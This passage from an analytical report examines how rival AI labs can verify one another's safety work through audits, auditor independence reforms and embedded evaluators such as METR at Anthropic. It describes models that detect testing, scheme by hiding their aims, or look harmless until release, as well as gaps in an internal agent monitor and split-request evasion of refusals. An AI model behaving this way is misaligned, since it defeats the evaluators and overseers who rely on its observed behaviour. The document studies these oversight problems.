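In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki predicts that the main forms of alignment auditing will degrade further as pretraining improves, and that models will more often notice when someone is testing or training them.

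A clean monitoring log is becoming less convincing to rivals because a careless lab can increasingly produce one too, if its model misbehaves where the monitor can't see. A lab that monitors its models as diligently as it did a year ago may also catch less, so rivals can't assume that the same effort still gives the same protection. They will have to rely more on evidence about the lab's practices and resources, and only the lab holds most of that evidence.

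### Rewarding the work that outsiders can count

Judging a lab by the safety work that outsiders can check, such as the number of tests it runs, could lead it to neglect other safety work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employee who divides their attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measurable tasks makes the employee work harder on them, partly by neglecting the others. If the neglected work is important enough, and the employee would do a reasonable amount of it without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage. One of their examples is teachers, who might respond to bonuses for test scores by spending less time on skills that the tests don't cover.

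Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff. It assigns *x* to standard tests that outsiders can count and the other *y* to open-ended work, such as following up a strange result that no test was designed to catch. Each kind of work is worth more when the lab does more of the other, so let total protection be √(*xy*). A lab that cares only about protection splits its staff evenly and gets √(50 × 50) = 50.

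Now suppose that rivals, customers and regulators reward the lab for the tests they can count, and that each person on standard tests brings in a benefit worth 0.75 units of protection. To maximize √(*xy*) + 0.75*x*, the lab will put 80 people on tests and 20 on everything else. The number outsiders see rises by 60%, but protection falls from 50 to √(80 × 20), or 40.

The lab in this example cares about safety and publishes accurate figures, yet it is less safe than it was before anyone asked for proof. The reward might also persuade it to hire more safety staff, but at the same 80:20 split it would need 125 people to get back to a protection level of 50.

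The effect could be smaller in practice, or even reverse. If standard tests reveal most of the strange results worth investigating, more testing makes the open-ended work easier, so rewarding the testing helps that work too. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one does not distract anyone from the other. A lab could set up a separate team for open-ended investigation and fix its budget in advance. Rivals would then need to know that the team kept its budget and best people as the release date approached.

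## What can an outside auditor establish?

A lab might let an auditor see files that it won't show a competitor. In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public information systematically examines a company's claims and practices. How much a rival can rely on the result depends on how much the auditor accepted without checking and who paid for the audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, sets out a detailed plan for such audits. That same month, Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of the top labs, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practice first-hand, and their employers would probably get more work if audits became more common.

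### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). A higher level means that the auditors take less on trust, not that the company is safer. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a lab's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they do | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
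| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside; its written reasoning; an organisation chart and written statements from the company | Run private tests for dangerous capabilities, try briefly to break the safeguards, interview key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and of decisions | Repeat some of the lab's own tests, look for sandbagging, compare policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
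| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Monitor models and computing use continuously, review major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and the physical hardware | Inspect without warning, test chips for tampering, offer bounties to whistleblowers, have separate teams check independently | Possibly late 2027 |

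Brundage and colleagues based the dates for the top two levels on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

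The main difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch errors but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. At AAL-1 they largely accept what the company tells them. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but they wouldn't know whether the company follows its own written procedures. At AAL-2 they can detect negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine, but they still assume that those areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

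AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, including large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. They would do this partly through compute accounting, which tracks where a company's computing power goes and would show a big secret project as a gap in the accounts. Brundage and colleagues expect only AAL-4 auditors to rule out significant deception by a company with ample resources and a strong motive to cheat. Even at that level, someone could invent a method of evasion that the designers hadn't considered.

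### Which level would a rival need?

A rival wants to know that a lab did the safety work it promised, did it properly, acted on the findings and has no riskier project elsewhere. An AAL-2 audit could establish most of this for a single release. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. Confirming that there is no riskier project elsewhere would take an AAL-3 audit, because AAL-2 auditors can miss systems they aren't told about.

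Whether a rival could settle for AAL-2 depends on what kind of carelessness it suspects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AAL-2 audit passes 95% of careful labs, 20% of labs that are merely sloppy, and 90% of labs that set out to deceive. A rival that starts out 50% confident that a lab is careful, and worries only about sloppiness, should be 83% confident after a pass. If it worries only about deception, it should be just 51% confident. If it thinks sloppiness and deception are equally likely, it should be 63% confident, slightly below the two-thirds it needed before being careful itself in the first version of the two-lab game.

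Suppose that an AAL-3 audit passes 20% of careless labs of either kind. The same rival would reach 83% confidence that the lab was careful, whichever problem it feared. A hostile rival that began with 20% confidence would reach only 54%. To reach two-thirds, it would need an audit that no more than about 12% of careless labs could pass. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect that a party who believes the company would exploit any chance to deceive its auditors would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They suggest AAL-4 for cases such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China.

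AAL-2 therefore looks adequate for labs that think their rivals are rushed but basically truthful. Commercial rivals as suspicious as those who responded to Amodei's essay would need AAL-3, and rival governments would need AAL-4. Neither level would be ready before 2027, according to the January 2026 estimates.

Even a less ambitious audit can make a lab's refusal to share records informative. A lab can cite commercial secrecy when a rival asks for its records, but it has less of an excuse to refuse an auditor who is bound to keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a company denies them access without good reason, and to list in the report whatever they could not examine.

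Auditors would also need a standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a lab against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own promises, because those promises may not commit it to much. But they acknowledge that no existing criteria are both widely accepted and sufficiently detailed.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

Auditors can be right about everything they examined and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this can happen.

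Auditors may look at the lab's best-behaved model. A lab has many models, including research versions, early builds for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Outsiders most want to know about the flagship, which the lab has probably checked most thoroughly. A good result for the flagship is weak evidence that an internal model with fewer safeguards is safe.

After an audit, a company can make its system riskier by relaxing a filter, connecting the model to a new tool or routing some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors specify the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and that the certificate lapse when those conditions change. But there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

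Safe parts may also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses to help with an attack might still help someone who splits the attack into harmless-looking requests and sends them from several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this technique, and investigators later found people using it. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model may keep the overall risk low. Testing the model alone could therefore make a lab look better or worse than it is.

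Finally, a company may limit how fast customers use its model and watch for abuse, but leave the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors had tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, and they suspect there are other cases the public hasn't heard about.

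AAL-1 auditors can avoid only some of these mistakes. At AAL-2, they would check that the model they tested is the one customers use, which guards against some changes in settings. They would also examine more of the safeguards around it, but they could still miss a riskier system that the company hadn't mentioned.

### What outside assessors do now

According to Brundage and colleagues' survey of the field, audits in the full sense did not yet exist by the end of 2025. Outside assessors mostly tested models, and most had no more access than an ordinary user. The few with early access rarely got more than a few weeks, and often only days. In some cases, the company strictly limited how many questions assessors could ask, or updated the model halfway through the evaluation. Assessors almost never had access to training data or the inner workings of models.

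Organisations got much less scrutiny. Assessors usually couldn't see how a company made decisions or which models it used internally, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) summarises an April 2026 interview in which Brundage was still arguing for examining whole organisations instead of individual models.

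The companies also have a good deal of control over what assessors can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which require assessors to get written approval before they publish. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also says it offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

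One of the best-documented examples of outside scrutiny concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, so OpenAI had to consider whether a malicious user could make it dangerous in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Its researchers tried to do so themselves before the release. They asked outsiders to review their methods rather than repeat the work, reasoning that few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

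METR, one of the reviewers, received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model. It also met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the attempts to bring out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days.

METR (2025) reports that it made 17 recommendations in the review, six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the experts, so the new model's score might decide whether OpenAI classed that model as highly capable. OpenAI reran the test with a corrected version and added similar material to its adversarial training. It counted nine of the 17 recommendations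 as adopted, while METR counted eight. In the document that accompanied the model, OpenAI also listed the recommendations it had not adopted.

METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented. The exception was a request for clear criteria for classing a model as highly capable. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen and registered them.

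METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI ran the tests and improved them after criticism. It is much weaker evidence that the results constrained the decision to release the model, because METR could not check whether anyone had changed the threshold after seeing the scores. METR also did not assess the merits of the release.

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication and asked for one material edit, the removal of a passage comparing the published paper with the confidential draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. But the passage was about how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear thresholds, which is what a rival would most want to read about.

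### Who pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and under the original system each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

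Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year trial with the state regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
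- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and a suspicious number fell just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

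Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the plants did this because they expected the regulator to get reliable reports. The regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

The trial cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, for example, auditors could take the higher pay and audit no better, and checks would do less good if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor.

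The lesson is harder to apply to AI. A second team can easily check a pollution reading by visiting the same chimney with the same instruments. A second team could also rerun an AI auditor's tests, and Brundage and colleagues suggest having another auditor repeat some audits with equivalent access. But a judgement about whether managers had taken a warning seriously would be harder to repeat. Frontier AI also has only a handful of labs, few auditors and no agreed limits, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants, dozens of audit firms and a numerical limit for each pollutant.

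AI assessors depend on labs for access at least as much as for money. Many are nonprofits with philanthropic funding, but even an assessor that refuses a lab's fee needs the lab's permission to examine its next model. Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove the pressure to please the lab if the lab could still choose its auditor. Random assignment may therefore be the most useful part of the Gujarat reforms for AI, although it would require several competent auditors.

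### Lessons from finance and aviation

Accountants have struggled with the same conflict of interest for much longer. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing a lot of business if it displeased Enron, and it could end up auditing arrangements it had helped design. Brundage and colleagues also cite Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as a warning about auditors who rely on a few large clients.

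After Enron, the United States restricted the consulting work auditors could do for their clients and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found superficial, box-ticking work. Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, yet much of the public believes a clean audit rules it out. A rival that read an AAL-1 report as proof of honesty would make the same mistake.

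Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator lets a company certify its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. The Boeing employees who did this were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020.

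The gpt-oss review had a little of the same structure, because OpenAI ran the experiments and outsiders checked its methods. Unlike Boeing's employees, who could not easily publish their disagreements, these reviewers worked for other organisations and could do so with OpenAI's approval. But they depended on OpenAI to run the tests and report the results accurately.

### Making auditors independent

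Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies, mostly from finance. An accreditation programme would certify that auditors had the necessary skills. An oversight body modelled on the accounting board would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw credentials from those who did poor work. Cooling-off periods would keep people from moving straight between a lab and the firm that audits it. Lead auditors could not own shares in a company they were auditing, and audit firms could not earn too much from any one client.

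Brundage and colleagues also want labs to stop paying their auditors directly. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the large businesses that use the models. They don't recommend any one of these options, because there is little evidence about how well each works, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. Their plan for AAL-3 already requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

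A shortage of experts makes outside audits harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to assess frontier AI safety. Many other qualified people have worked for the labs and still own shares in them, which they may not be able to sell quickly if the company is private. Conflict-of-interest rules strict enough to stop people auditing their former colleagues could exclude much of the available talent. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent lab employees could do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. They also suggest training academic researchers to enlarge the pool.

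Other professions often limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for six frontier labs would get at least a sixth of its fees, or about 17%, from one of them, so it would need other clients or a higher limit.

If the same firm audited several labs, it could compare them directly, which would be useful to a rival. But it would also learn each lab's secrets, and labs might worry about leaks. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem by letting a small, separate team read confidential files in a secure room. Labs could do the same, or divide the most sensitive material among several auditors, although each auditor would then see less of the whole.

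Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones. A few million dollars a year is little compared with what a leading lab spends on computing power, but a start-up might abandon a product if it had to pay for even a basic audit. Auditors usually have far less money than the labs, and a single lawsuit over a critical report could ruin them, so they might decline to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

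An oversight body with real powers would need legislation, but six companies have agreed to engage outside auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that their accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. An auditor adds in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. In Gujarat, the going price for an audit had already fallen below the cost of doing the measurements.

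## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. An auditor who visits for a few weeks depends heavily on what the company thinks to show them, while an embedded evaluator can ask staff why a test ended early and may hear about a project that nobody mentioned to the auditors. This could help verify that the lab has no riskier project elsewhere, which is the hardest claim to check from outside.

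Amodei made embedded evaluators the first of his three steps in September and called them the key to verifying any commitment about pace. He wanted them to check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He cited as a precedent the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish without the company's editorial control.

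### What Anthropic agreed to

A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees got company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

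METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides whether something falls within a category. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

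Anthropic also named two other evaluators: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said it was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they assess. SecureBio is well suited to testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Accenture can afford to lose a client more easily than a small nonprofit can, but it also sells AI consulting, so a rival would want to know what other business it does with Anthropic.

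The October terms give METR more freedom than it had in its other recent work on Anthropic. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit the summary. Anthropic could also have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had agreed to do before the new access began.

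| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (published 1 September) | Mainly scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview; also ten business days of access to the model | Edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section of a risk report (20 October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part; it did neither |
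| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research (5 November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact anything non-public; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Embedded team (terms announced 15 October) | Laptops, office space and internal tools | Redact material in set categories, with no veto |

The assessment METR published in November is the fullest account so far of what evaluators found inside a frontier lab. It isn't a clean test of the new terms, because METR started it a month before Amodei's essay and Anthropic had a much broader right to redact it than the categories announced in October allow.

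Other labs have made a looser promise. Under the White House accord, which OpenAI also signed, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, who need not be embedded. OpenAI has let outsiders in at least once. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to its report on a three-week exercise there by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents up to 21 July, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

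For a rival interested in safety effort, those three weeks may have been more useful than the eleven at Anthropic. The evaluators tested whether a safeguard worked and found gaps in it. A return visit is still needed to check the fix, since a careless lab could also claim to have fixed the gaps.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which are credits for using Anthropic's models, and used most of them to analyse the data.

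The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

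METR also weighed evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run.

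Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how they performed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the lack of unrestricted access to internal systems among the study's main limitations.

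All of this concerns how fast Anthropic was moving, not how carefully. METR had planned one check that came closer to measuring safety effort, which looked at how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. It may have done so because compute figures are commercially sensitive, rather than because the split was embarrassing. But a careless lab would have had at least as much reason to drop the check, so a rival should be slightly less confident that Anthropic was being careful.

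METR did test one of Anthropic's safety judgements at the same time. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that its models are automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Rivals need findings like this because they concern whether a lab applied its own standard strictly. A short audit of a released product would probably have missed it.

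Rivals can also benefit from knowing how fast a company is developing AI systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when firms find out quickly that a rival has sped up. METR published its findings only a week after its work at Anthropic ended. It also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which reveals progress that outsiders couldn't see from launch dates. But competitors might learn that the leader is moving twice as fast without learning how careful it is, which would give them a reason to hurry.

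### Trusting a conclusion without the evidence

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but most of the key evidence behind them is missing, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

To guard against misleading redactions, METR has the right to disclose that the company made redactions and whether its findings depend significantly on what they hide. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A rival can then see at least roughly where evidence is missing and how much. Otherwise, a company could cut awkward paragraphs and leave a report that looked complete.

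The rival still can't tell what it would have concluded from the missing material. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The conclusion therefore depended on judgement, and another team might have reached a different one from the same evidence.

How much this matters depends on how much the rival trusts the evaluator. Suppose a sound evaluator gives a good report to 95% of careful labs and 10% of careless ones, while an overly friendly evaluator gives a good report to 95% of both. If a rival starts out 50% confident that a lab is careful and is certain that the evaluator is sound, a good report should raise its confidence to 90%. If it is only 50% sure that the evaluator is sound, its confidence should rise to 64%. To reach the two-thirds confidence required in the first version of the two-lab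 game, the rival would have to be at least 56% sure that the evaluator is sound.

A hostile rival that sees only a one-in-five chance that the lab is careful would have to be about 98% sure of the evaluator to be convinced that it is. Few competitors will be that sure of an evaluator the lab invited in unless they can check its reasoning.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was giving her own views, argues that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous verdict from a friendly one, and labs can shop for friendly ones. She adds that competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult.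 A redacted report therefore also deprives other labs of techniques they could copy.

A competitor can copy more than safety techniques. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. If he is right, full publication would make the finding easier for rivals to trust but would also speed up their work. Releasing data that bear on safety but not on training methods would avoid this problem, and the narrower October categories seem to attempt that. They would still let Anthropic withhold details of a model's architecture, and those details might matter to an argument that the model is easy to monitor.

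Rival labs can judge better than the public whether METR's estimate is plausible, even without the redacted figures, because they run similar experiments and know how fast their own models are improving. That knowledge is less help in judging whether someone at Anthropic overruled a safety team.

Legislators have less evidence than either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy is a good reason not to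 publish something but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. A committee that had read the evidence could give rivals a second opinion on METR's interpretation, though probably not an expert one.

### Why look at training?

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, wants evaluators inside for a different reason. In May, it argued that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's inner workings, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless until its release (Apollo Research, 2026).

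Access to training would let evaluators look for scheming as it develops. Apollo is most concerned about this behaviour, in which a model hides its real aims while pretending to cooperate. Suppose that halfway through training, a model begins to write that it should please its graders, and later stops. It may no longer be trying to please them, or it may have learned not to write about it. Someone who tests only the final version will see the same behaviour in both cases, but an evaluator who can read the earlier transcripts and see what the developers changed in between has a chance of telling them apart.

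This matters to a rival because safety work during training leaves few signs in the finished model. A lab that investigated the warning and fixed its cause might release a model that scores the same as one from a lab that only trained the warning away.

Developers know much more about their own training runs than any outsider can. But Apollo Research argues that understanding how scheming arises also takes skills that companies don't need for building products. A specialist organisation could develop those skills and apply them at several labs, provided that labs routinely allow outside reviews of training. It could also compare them and tell whether one was unusually lax.

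Apollo would have the reviewer study the sensitive material and report only the conclusion, so that the developer gains credibility without giving away secrets. This is in tension with Cotra's objection to bare verdicts, but both seem right about different questions. An honest reviewer can report in a sentence whether a lab investigated a warning before it resumed training, because that question has a fairly definite answer. Cotra's objection is much stronger when the reviewer has to judge whether the investigation was good enough.

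Cotra also doubts that evaluators have much to verify yet. She thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would like outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence. An embedded team could do this well, because it can follow up surprises. But rivals would learn more from its findings about the danger than about whether the lab had kept its promises, and if those promises were vague, no one could show that the lab had broken them.

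METR has also tried to look beyond single models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) planned periodic assessments of the risk of losing control at each company as a whole, to be combined into public reports on the industry. METR published a *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026 and drew on it when evaluating Mythos 5.1. Assessing several companies together is attractive to rivals because each would know that the others had faced similar questions. But comparing companies requires consistent methods. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point on the day Anthropic announced its terms and added that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights.

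### Is METR independent enough?

Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that it is not. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges doubts that an accounting firm with comparable ties could legally audit a client.

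METR also has financial ties to AI labs. It refuses cash from them but accepts tokens, which labs sell. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which got money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive works there.

METR in effect handles conflicts of interest by disclosing them and letting people judge its work. For instance, it revealed that a member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure helps readers discount a finding, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

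METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic is better evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. They still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to mention the missing answer.

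The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem, because a friendly evaluator might have reported it too. It was uncomfortable for a company calling for restraint, but it also fit Amodei's earlier argument that AI was accelerating AI research and that the industry should therefore slow down.

Gyges also thinks METR is too small. METR had told reporters it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks put in about 1,100 hours, which a company of 2,000 would match in 33 minutes. Money is probably not the main constraint any more, because METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. At an assumed $500,000 per evaluator per year, that would fund 142 years of one evaluator's work, although METR has many other uses for the money. It may be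 harder to find enough qualified people who don't own shares in a lab.

A small team can still be useful if it chooses what to inspect. If it examines a random 5% of a lab's safety decisions, it has a 5% chance of catching a single breach, but a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20. Six people could therefore expose repeated breaches but would probably miss a single disastrous one. This works only if the company can't steer them away from the sample, and in the November assessment it could decline requests.

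METR works inside Anthropic with Anthropic's permission, which Anthropic could withdraw. Gyges ranks this objection last, but it seems the hardest to answer. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

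Because Anthropic made its arrangement with METR public, rivals would notice and become suspicious if Anthropic ended it. They would be less likely to notice if Anthropic refused requests one at a time. METR's freedom to report refusals reduces that risk, as it did when Anthropic dropped the compute check, but only if METR remains willing to use it.

### What bank supervisors can do

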